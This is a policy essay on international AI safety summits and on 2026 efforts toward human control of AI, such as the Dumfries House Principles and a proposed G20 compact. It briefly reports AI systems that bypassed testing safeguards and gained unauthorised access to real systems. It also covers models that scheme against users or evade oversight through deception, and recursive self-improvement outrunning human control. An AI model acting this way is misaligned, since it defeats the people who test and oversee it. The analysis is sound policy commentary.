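Judging by the counts, governments removed a great deal of language about risk and added only a little about innovation, although people often describe the change as a move from safety to innovation. The only risk left in the Paris statement was to the integrity of information, which is a present harm.

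Counts like these can mislead, partly because the Bletchley text is nearly twice as long as Seoul's. Relative to length, the use of "risk" still falls by more than half from Bletchley to Seoul, but "safety" becomes slightly more common. Names also inflate the counts, since three of Seoul's eight uses of "safety" are in names such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The choice of document matters even more, because the Seoul figures cover only the leaders' text, while most of that summit's language on severe risks is in the ministers' statement and the companies' pledges. Governments wrote their most detailed description of the problem of biological weapons a day after the leaders' declaration. Anyone who read only the declaration would conclude that they had stopped worrying about it.

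Counting uses of "development" is close to useless as a measure, because the word can mean building an AI system or making a country richer. Four of its five uses at Bletchley concern economic development. In New Delhi only one clearly does, in the phrase "economic and social development", and most of the others are about training workers, scientific research or building software. The New Delhi declaration is certainly about helping poorer countries, but that is clear only from reading it, not from counting the word.

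The texts may have changed because governments came to think the danger was smaller, because the hosts changed the subject, or because larger groups could agree on less. Within their limits, the counts help to choose between these explanations.

The first and largest fall in the use of the word "risk" came between Bletchley and Seoul. The size of the group cannot explain it, because the guest list stayed the same and only 11 parties signed the leaders' text in Seoul. Size matters more in New Delhi, since 90 countries were very unlikely to endorse a strong warning if only 22 would endorse a list of issues to think about.

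Some evidence suggests that governments changed their minds, but it comes mainly from the United States, where a new administration openly rejected the earlier approach. The evidence from India is less clear. In the foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister praised tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments of the kind companies had made in Seoul, but the declaration mentions neither. Because the declaration needed ninety signatures and the foreword only one, the Indian government may have been more worried than the declaration suggests. As host, however, it could have pushed harder.

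On the whole, the hosts' priorities explain most of the change.

### Retreat, or an overdue answer

CEPA wrote after New Delhi that the world of Bletchley had "vanished", and that governments now saw AI more as an economic prize than as a danger. Transformer had predicted much the same shortly before the summit, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum on AI safety diplomacy, told Transformer that covering seven themes would dilute "what was started at Bletchley".

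On this view, the early summits got results because they were small and focused on a subject no other forum covered. The UN and several other bodies already worked on development and access, and by copying them, the summit series gave up what had made it effective.

Defenders of the wider agenda reply that the narrow one never offered much to most of the world. Ravindran argued that extreme risk may be a fine topic for countries that do not need AI to provide basic services, but that elsewhere AI could bring a doctor's knowledge to people who will never have enough doctors. In this view, it was wrong to start the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk".

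That figure of one in a million was surely offhand, but it is still ten times Huw Price's upper limit for acceptable risk to humanity. Ravindran's point does not depend on the number, though. A health minister with too few clinics may reasonably put access first even if the risk is larger than that, particularly since most of the decisions that could reduce it are made in America and China.

Cuéllar makes the argument more carefully. People near a new industry may see its harms first, while people who have never had its benefits have different priorities. He points out that fossil fuels polluted the places where factories stood but also brought cheap fertiliser and transport to people who had neither. He argues that a summit will not get a global conversation about AI's risks unless it takes the benefits seriously. He thinks governments still underrate the risk of losing control of AI, and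 he does not oppose the Bletchley agenda.

Some people who work on safety partly agree. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the field had not done a good job of bringing in the Global South, "which is a flaw". At the summit, research groups from South Africa, India and Brazil were to start a joint network on AI safety, which the 150-person meeting in Buckinghamshire was unlikely to produce.

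### Was New Delhi really about safety?

Ravindran also disputes that the summit neglected safety. According to the notes published with the podcast, more than 60% of the summit's events and discussions focused on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". That figure would seriously weaken the case that New Delhi was a retreat if it counted only safety events.

In the conversation, Ravindran gives the 60% figure as a personal estimate ("I would say") and lists the subjects as "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Critics say access to AI is the subject that replaced safety, and nearly any international event involves collaboration across borders. He also includes debates about open-source models and treats job losses as a safety issue. These are defensible uses of the word "safety", but a definition that broad would cover a good share of any AI conference.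 The figure does not show how many sessions dealt with misuse or loss of control.

Safety disappeared from the summit's declaration, but some participants in New Delhi still talked about it. Bengio presented the safety report there. Brookings reported that civil society groups discussed how to test models whose abilities have outgrown existing tests, and concluded that safety was continuing as a practical matter of testing and standards.

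Both sides also weaken their case by treating safety and development as rivals. Ray of the Atlantic Council gives the example of an AI system that advises small farmers. If its makers train it to be accurate on average, it could fail in an extreme season, when a confident wrong forecast would do the most damage. Losing a crop this way is a safety problem that nobody at Bletchley discussed. But solving it would do nothing about biological weapons, and a government could easily fund one kind of work and neglect the other.

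Judging by Seoul, the summits could widen their agenda without doing less about extreme risk. Leaders there added access and innovation, and ministers and companies went further on severe risks than before. France and India also widened the agenda, but they did not keep a separate place for extreme risk.

Lucia Velasco and colleagues had proposed such a place before Paris. In one track, a core group of leading countries would deal with the governance of advanced AI, with AI companies taking part. A second track, open to many more countries, would deal with AI in the public interest. Velasco defended the idea to Transformer by asking why an AI superpower would discuss its national security with a country that builds no advanced AI.

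The two-track design is sensible for reaching agreements, but it would have revived the old complaint about which countries get a seat. The proposed core group has 15 countries and the EU, and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, would have moved to the second track, even though a catastrophe would affect their people as much as anyone else.

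### Who gained from the wider agenda

The critics who wanted more discussion of present harms in 2023 do not think they got it as the focus on extreme risk declined. If that focus had been crowding out present harms, its decline should have left more room for them.

Chinasa Okolo complained after Bletchley that the main discussions had ignored the workers who label data for AI companies. In 2026, Alanoca and Okolo wrote that solidarity and societal impact had never been central to the summits and "now seem to have been fully sidelined". They saw New Delhi as a continuation of Paris, with governments moving away from both safety and governance towards promoting national champions, the domestic companies a state backs to compete abroad.

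Part of their evidence concerns scheduling and room assignments. Heads of the large technology companies appeared on the fourth day, when the main discussions had little place for civil society. A dozen chief executives might have more influence on such an event than half a million attendees. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, raised civil society's limited role on a panel the organisers had put in a distant room, in the last session of the last day. Nelson also noted that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

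The AI Now Institute had expected something like this a month before the summit. It pointed out that public interest AI was an official theme in Paris, but most of the news was about Macron boasting about French companies. It also asked who would profit from "access" in India. The Indian government presents its public digital systems as an alternative to American technology companies, yet Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate payments on its open network. Wider access to AI might work the same way, with local start-ups building on foreign models while foreign companies keep most of the money and control. American companies had already announced education, farming and health programmes in India.

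This is a serious criticism, but it would be unfair to say that ordinary Indians gained nothing. A farmer who gets useful advice in her own language is better off even if an American company also profits. The companies had also benefited from the narrower agenda.

AI Now also criticized Bletchley. It thinks voluntary pledges about future risks create an illusion of progress, and it wondered whether campaigners should engage with the summits at all. But it credited Bletchley with unintentionally provoking a loud argument about existing harms, because the British government had put existential risk first. The broader agendas of the later summits gave critics less to oppose.

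### Geneva in 2027

The series moves to Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is already lined up as partner for 2028. Naming hosts this far ahead is close to what Velasco and colleagues recommended. They also wanted past, present and future hosts to agree on a shared agenda for several years, so that a subject could stay on it after the government that chose it had finished hosting.

Commentators have conflicting hopes for the Geneva summit. Ravindran wants it to keep the focus on the Global South and commit more resources to carrying out its agreements. Cuéllar would like governments to study how AI is changing families and workplaces, and to share methods for detecting models that scheme against their users. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda and participants to receive financial help, since Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities and visas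 are another barrier to attending. Chatham House doubts that any summit of this size can settle much, and would rather experts and regional groups work out solutions before bringing them to the large meetings.

One governance expert told Transformer that the important thing was for the summit series to survive, so that governments would have somewhere to meet if something went badly wrong. Transformer called this a depressingly low bar. It is low, but Switzerland could return the agenda to its earlier focus under the same rule that let France and India change it.

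## The return of human control as a diplomatic demand in 2026

Human control of AI, which France and India had let drop from the summit agenda, returned as a diplomatic demand before the Geneva summit. In one week of September 2026, a king, a group of presidents and prime ministers, and the heads of leading AI companies all called for stronger control over AI, outside the summit series. By the end of November, the British government had made human control of AI the main aim of its coming year chairing the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The results so far are a set of voluntary principles, a joint appeal and an unsigned proposal called the "Manchester Compact".

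### One week in September

King Charles held the first of these events on 17 September at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. His guests included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief and Britain's AI minister. Gioino (2026) reports in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* that the King asked them to consider what "fundamental principles" should guide AI, and whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

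When he spoke of "existential dangers", the phrase the press focused on, he was referring to AI "falling into the wrong hands", which is misuse rather than loss of control.

AI companies were already arguing about restraint. Earlier that month a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic after telling colleagues that unchecked development of superintelligent AI risked human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with an essay proposing that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Huang thought each company should take responsibility for its own products, and said so again at Dumfries House. (A slowdown would presumably also mean fewer sales for Nvidia.)

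On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries put their names to it, as did the president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and asked for three things:

- companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation
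- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold

The last of these would give governments a way to respond together to a dangerous model, something ministers in Seoul had not provided. The leaders used the word "mandatory" in a request to companies about their own protocols, so it is weaker than it sounds.

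The appeal began with text messages between heads of government, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper that Canada's prime minister had replied "We're in" within ten minutes. Britain, the United States and China were not among the names on the appeal that day.

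The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter of 2023, welcomed the appeal but wanted more. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called the appeal the first time heads of state had recognised that companies could not manage the risks alone, overlooking Rishi Sunak's statement in 2023 that companies should not mark their own homework. Brakel also noted that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just proposed on-site inspectors, and warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return.

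On 23 September, company heads made their case at the UN. Amodei said there that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, had arrived in New York with his own plan. He told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a worldwide agreement on AI, and that its ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). That ambition may explain why Britain did not join the appeal, since a broker has some reason to stay out of one party's campaign.

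### The Dumfries House Principles

The King's guests and others spent the autumn turning the September discussion into a text. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises talks on international affairs, ran the process confidentially and published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society. Ditchley had also hosted a preliminary discussion for the Bletchley summit that included Chinese participants.

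The first principle is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", and the second is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others cover the environment, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work and education. The contributors also say that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Governments had avoided the word "existential" in the Bletchley Declaration.

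The Dumfries House Principles are narrower on human control than some of the coverage suggested. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said they require that humans always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate". *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists all ten headings, and the relevant one is "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". Accountability means that somebody answers for what a system does, which is possible even if nobody could have stopped it.

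Each principle comes with "practical implications". One, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which draws on a Politico report, is that anyone facing a very serious decision involving AI, for instance in health, schooling or a court case, should be able to appeal to a human. Critics of Bletchley had wanted roughly this kind of protection, although the reported areas do not include hiring, their favourite example.

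It is doubtful whether the companies have promised anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories, but Ditchley refers only to participants who contributed and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Nobody will check whether companies follow the principles, and there are no penalties for ignoring them. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary but, unlike these principles, specified when a company should hold back a model.

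Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, welcomed the principles but said that companies could not go on as if they alone decided what happens. He wanted governments to act on the companies' own warnings. Thesis9 sees some value in the text as something to quote back at a company that later behaves badly. That argument is slightly persuasive, though campaigners could already use the Seoul commitments in the same way.

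### Burnham's warning

Burnham made his most detailed case on 30 November, to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned of AI systems "that could build themselves without human control", a process known as recursive self-improvement.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains how this could happen. AI agents already write and run code for AI companies and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. Better AI can do more of this research, which in turn produces better AI. Recursive self-improvement is the point at which this loop can continue without people.

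This could weaken human control in two ways. New abilities, including ones useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, might arrive faster than anyone can test models and build safeguards. And as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next, so a flaw in one could presumably pass to its successors unnoticed. The institute says the speed and extent of the change are uncertain, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

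Burnham relied on a four-page letter from the institute's directors, which he had asked them to publish. De Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November, the day before the hearing. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the letter's main conclusion. The institute believes, though it remains "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

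The warning is still heavily hedged, but it goes further than the one at Bletchley. The roundtable on loss of control there found only that it could not rule out an existential threat, while the directors believe it could happen. They said that nobody has shown that current techniques will work, but did not say that those techniques will fail.

Burnham was less cautious than his advisers. In his written statement, he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and he told the MPs that "we're at the tipping point". The letter is too uncertain to justify that much confidence about timing. However, he read the words "highly uncertain" aloud and said the picture was not "all doom".

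He also avoided Sunak's vocabulary. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the Nordic appeal or in the government's account of the hearing, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Diplomacy in 2026 returned mainly to loss of control, described as a practical problem for governments. Talk of extinction came more from people inside the companies.

### What prompted the change

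Burnham said in September that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him reconsider. By then, Coxon had resigned, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had all backed a slowdown. The proposal for a G20 deal therefore came before the institute's letter and was at least partly a response to warnings from within the industry.

Burnham faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would pose a species-ending risk within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

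Governments could also point to specific security incidents. The Nordic and other leaders cited AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In late November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

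The attack made the warning more urgent, but it cannot have inspired a plan that Burnham had announced two months earlier. It is also not good evidence about self-improving AI, because if people used AI to attack a welfare department, that was misuse. Investigators also had not established who was responsible, and the government said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI.

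The evidence about AI research bears most directly on loss of control, and it explains why Burnham spoke more strongly in November than in September, when he promised not to become a "doom-monger". The institute wrote that the prospect of self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Much of what anyone knows about this still comes from the companies. Two days before the hearing, Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research.

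### The Manchester Compact beside Bletchley

Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign the compact at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. He has proposed four guardrails for it:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
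4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreed in November 2023 | A proposal, with no agreed text |
| Evidence cited | Mostly expert warnings and early signs of dangerous abilities | The institute's assessment, AI's growing role in AI research, recent cyberattacks |
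| Forum | A new summit, with guests chosen by Britain | The G20, whose membership is fixed |
| Remedies | Shared research, further meetings, cooperation on testing | Ability to intervene, incident reporting, independent checks, protection against misuse |
| Who must agree | Any invited government willing to sign | Normally every G20 member, including the United States, China and Russia |

The evidence has improved most. Sunak's alarm owed a good deal to a meeting in May 2023 with three company heads, who told him the pace of development was "surprising even to them", as he recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Burnham had spoken to two of the same three by the time of the hearing, but he also has an institute that has spent three years testing frontier models.

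The remedies are also more specific, though some more than others. A government could require incident reporting and independent checks next year, and California already requires incident reporting. The opening guardrail is an aim rather than a rule, because researchers do not yet know how to ensure that a very capable system does what people want, as the institute's letter says. More signatures will not provide a method.

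None of the four guardrails limits recursive self-improvement, the danger Burnham raised when introducing them. A developer could satisfy the second and third, report truthfully that its models were now designing their successors, and continue that work. Brakel wanted countries to press companies to restrict recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers had made it safe. Burnham might reply that checks and openness have to come first, since a government cannot enforce a limit on research it cannot see.

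Raising the issue at the G20 is a gamble. The group brings together the leaders who matter most, and Britain does not have to persuade them to attend a special event. But Britain cannot exclude governments likely to object, as it could at Bletchley, and some useful participants are not members, including Singapore, whose minister chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control.

The timetable is another weakness, as Burnham admitted when he said the world could not wait until November 2027. He promised the institute would publish details of new international standards before the US-chaired G20 meeting in Miami. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the schedule will hold, judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

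### Washington, Beijing and enforcement

President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. Stanciuc reports that he has also called warnings that AI is an existential threat a "HOAX", though Burnham pointed out that Trump had acknowledged some of the risks.

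The United States might still sign a non-binding compact, as it did with the New Delhi declaration. But its signature will probably be harder to get the more Burnham insists on independent checks.

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a study group at the China-based World Internet Conference proposes a system centred on the UN. The group notes that Chinese policy already addresses "technological loss of control", and criticises countries that seek an advantage through export controls. It included researchers from several countries and wrote a year before Burnham named the compact, so the paper is not Beijing's answer to him, but it suggests that Chinese experts need little persuading about the danger. The harder questions are whether China would accept the G20 as the place to deal with it, and what China would want in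 return, given that Britain cannot offer to lift American restrictions on chips.

Even a signed compact would need a way to detect violations by countries or companies. Brakel wants governments to invest in technology that verifies what AI hardware is doing, so that China and the United States could check each other's compliance with a future deal. Burnham's four guardrails include checks on developers but not on states, and he has not said what would happen to a developer that refused the checks.

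Developers may refuse to submit their models for testing. According to AJ Bell, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. If the report is correct, the best-known public testing body in the world could not examine a model that its own government had reason to worry about, and had no power to require access.

Britain could change that without anyone else's consent. In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that capabilities that seemed hypothetical then now exist. But the cyber security bill that Burnham promoted on 30 November tightens the rules for hospitals, energy and water companies, data centres and IT providers. These are mostly organisations that an AI-assisted attack might hit, rather than the companies that build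 the models.

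## Did the early focus make the guardrails possible?

Andy Burnham inherited a public institute that tests frontier models, an annual scientific report on AI risk and a practice among AI companies of publishing safety frameworks. None of these existed at the start of 2023. Supporters of the Bletchley summit think they exist largely because Britain chose to put extreme risk first. But several governments and companies were already building guardrails that year, before the summit.

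### The groundwork argument

Elham Tabassi worked at NIST for 26 years before moving to the Brookings Institution. In the Brookings podcast *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Tabassi said the purpose of Bletchley was "getting the global actors aligned" on the view that advanced AI is useful but carries serious risks that countries share. Tabassi called this necessary groundwork. As more countries joined, the conversation could move from what to prevent to what to build. On this account, the later summits were a second stage of the same project, and critics are wrong to call them a retreat.

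Cameron Kerry, a Brookings colleague on the same podcast, was less enthusiastic about the first stage. Kerry described existential risks as "important, but somewhat abstract and longer term", and said that many countries cared more about short-term problems and getting access to the technology. Kerry was explaining why the agenda moved on, and did not say that Britain had chosen the wrong subject.

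Velasco and colleagues make a bolder causal claim in their Oxford-led memo. They call the first two summits a "forcing function" that pushed companies to give frontier safety a higher priority and prompted governments to act. They also say the summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. They give no examples, but the claim is believable, since a safety researcher asking for staff is in a better position when the chief executive is about to face a prime minister. One of the main authors, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit as Sunak's AI adviser, and another contributor works for Google DeepMind. They were unusually well placed to see what happened, but some of them were also assessing their own work.

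Other supporters care more about what the summit allowed politicians to say than about what it produced. Calum Chace wrote in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers* that "the taboo is broken." Chace thought no country's leader had raised the possibility of existential risk from AI before October 2023. But in May 2023 Sunak had put his name to a statement mentioning "existential threats", though far fewer people noticed it.

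For the groundwork argument to work, four things have to be true:

1. Before the summit, governments lacked a shared view of severe AI risk.
2. The focus on extreme risk at Bletchley gave them one.
3. The safety institutes and company pledges depended on that shared view.
4. The institutes and pledges restrain what developers do.

### How much governments came to agree

Governments did lack a shared view, at least outside the richest countries. The G7 had started its Hiroshima process in May 2023 "to promote guardrails for advanced AI systems at a global level", according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). But several governments that came to Bletchley, including China's and Kenya's, were not part of that process.

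Whether Bletchley produced a shared view depends on how much substance such a view needs. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government announced "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks". Ciaran Martin, who attended the first day, wrote for the Blavatnik School of Government that the most important problem the summit left behind was "the lack of consensus about what the challenges are". *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the results as "commonplace platitudes". The Institute for Government was more positive and put them near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

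These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Governments agreed that leaders should discuss severe AI risk, which was new for most of them, but they did not agree on how likely it was or what to do about it.

Even the limited agreement was fragile. Chace had written that there was "no going back", but there had been considerable backtracking by the Paris summit 15 months later. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that, from the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Participants who wanted to present their work on security threats and company frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city, and the *International AI Safety Report* was given a back room.

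The British institute and the report nevertheless outlasted this change of mood. Tabassi suggests judging any summit by whether anything continues after the headlines fade, and Bletchley does rather well on that test. But the survival of the institute and the report also suggests that they needed governments to agree only when setting them up, if at all.

### Whether the measures restrain anyone

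Companies have kept the Seoul pledges unevenly, so the best evidence of restraint comes from individual companies. In a February 2026 review of its own scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that the policy had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic is describing its own conduct, but the safeguards are real, and it described their cost as reasonable.

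The same review suggests that 28 governments are unlikely to reach a shared view of the risk, because even the company that built the models was often unsure. Anthropic had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed a danger threshold, but its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

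Voluntary restraint also weakened as companies had more to lose from it. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, that another company's dangerous model did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. By 2026 its main reason for rewriting the policy was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. That is a good argument for binding rules, which the early summits did not provide.

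### Guardrails that were already under way

The claim that institutes and pledges depended on Bletchley's focus is the easiest to test, because so much came before the summit.

In July 2023, several leading companies accepted eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful than any then available. The companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to look for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. They would check whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, helped with cyberattacks, or could control physical systems or copy itself. They would also check for bias and discrimination.

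More than three months before Bletchley, companies had promised to test for misuse and for one element of loss of control, and the same list covered a present harm. The document does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", so companies could agree to test for weapons without endorsing a theory about the end of humanity.

Anthropic's first scaling policy followed on 19 September. It covered catastrophic risks, which the company defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the structure from American biosafety levels, under which laboratories handling more dangerous germs need stricter precautions. A model would reach the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs of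 self-replication. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Eight months later, 16 companies accepted a similar principle in Seoul.

Two more measures appeared on 30 October, two days before the summit. One was a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 (2023) leaders welcomed in a statement that put AI's "innovative opportunities" ahead of its risks. The AI company Inflection said in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on the July commitments. The White House had promised in July to work with allies on such a code. Company pledges had thus already led to an international text through Washington and the G7, without going through the Bletchley summit.

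The other measure was President Biden's executive order. Its definition of the models that most concerned the US government included those that could help in "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Paul Scharre, commenting for CNAS (2023), an American security think tank, called all three dangers in the definition "somewhat speculative", though current models showed early signs of them. CSIS noted that the order set a lower computing threshold for compulsory reporting when models were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The American government had therefore written loss of control into a binding order before the Bletchley roundtable on the subject met.

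The EU was further along still. It was already finalising its AI Act when the G7 code came out, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. Negotiators settled the rules for models with "systemic risk" that December. The summits more plausibly influenced the later code of practice, which fills in the details of those rules.

| Guardrail | Date | Force | Likely debt to Bletchley |
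|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | Little |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023 | Voluntary | Some, through British interest in such policies |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Voluntary | Perhaps the timing |
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | Binding until January 2025 | Perhaps the timing |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Agreed December 2023 | Binding | Little for the law, more for the code of practice |

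The summit's supporters can point out that it may have influenced even measures that came before it, because Britain had announced it on 7 June. All the dates in the table are later than that, although the G7 and EU processes had started earlier. British officials asked companies to describe their safety policies ahead of the meeting, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* is one of the replies. There, Anthropic attributes its policy to its own belief that such protocols are essential. But in the policy itself, it thanks the non-profit ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, whose framework it followed, and also credits "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States.

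Martin makes a similar argument about Washington. Much of the press said the United States had upstaged the summit with its executive order. Martin thought that in a more optimistic country, people would have said a smaller power's initiative had forced the superpower to act. The summit may well have influenced the order's date, since deadlines matter to bureaucracies, but it is less likely to have shaped the content, because the White House had listed most of the same dangers in July.

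According to *On the UK Summit*, the taskforce that became the British institute had also published two progress reports before the summit, the second when the taskforce was 18 weeks old. The same worried government created both the taskforce and the summit, so little of the credit for the institute belongs to the summit.

The summit more plausibly helped such measures spread. *After the Summit* (2023) reports that Germany, Singapore and Canada expressed support at Bletchley for the British institute. Singapore and Canada later set up their own. Of the 12 company frameworks published by March 2025, nine came from developers that had none before Seoul. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, but it is hard to see what else would have led so many to do so by the same date, or led companies from China, South Korea and the Gulf to sign the same promise. The scientific report is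 another clear product of the summit.

### What else could explain it

Even if the early summits helped guardrails spread, that would not show that their focus on existential risk was responsible, because several other things set those summits apart.

The early summits had a narrow scope, which Velasco and colleagues compare to that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They think the treaty succeeded partly because it covered one well-defined problem. But a scope can be narrow without being about extinction. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to concentrate on "advanced AI", a category defined by how capable a system is rather than by how bad the consequences might be. A summit limited to hiring software might also have produced firm commitments, though nobody has tried holding one.

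The guest list was short and only a handful of companies were building the leading models, so a host could deal with every important company individually. Britain and South Korea were also capable and committed hosts. These advantages would have helped with almost any agenda.

Even Chace, who gives Bletchley a lot of credit, says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the alarm clock and that the summit only "disabled the snooze button". The shock of these products, rather than a British summit, explains why the White House, the G7 and the EU were all working on guardrails for the most capable models in the same few months, mostly without mentioning extinction.

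But the shock does not explain the remedies that governments and companies chose. A minister alarmed by ChatGPT in early 2023 might have worried about exam cheating, copyright or jobs, and would not obviously have thought to test whether a model can copy itself. Researchers who had spent years worrying about losing control of AI had those tests ready, or nearly ready, when politicians started looking for a response. Christiano and ARC Evals influenced the first scaling policy, and Anthropic developed its tests of autonomy with them. Concern about existential risk probably did shape the guardrails, but much of its influence came through technical work that predated the summit and did not depend on the agreement of 28 governments.

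Martin's own position suggests that people need not believe AI could cause extinction to want models tested for whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He is a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", meaning someone who sees AI as a useful technology that brings a series of separate and manageable security problems. He would also make the companies that build insecure systems liable for the results, which is more than any government promised at Bletchley.

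American policy in 2026 supports his argument. President Trump has called warnings of existential risk a hoax, yet his administration issued Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of these models without requiring licenses. Security concerns can apparently lead a government to oversee frontier models even when it is hostile to the Bletchley framing.

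Security is a limited substitute, though, because it leads people to ask what enemies might do with a model more readily than what the model might do by itself. NIST's 2026 priorities for the American centre, for example, left out loss of control.

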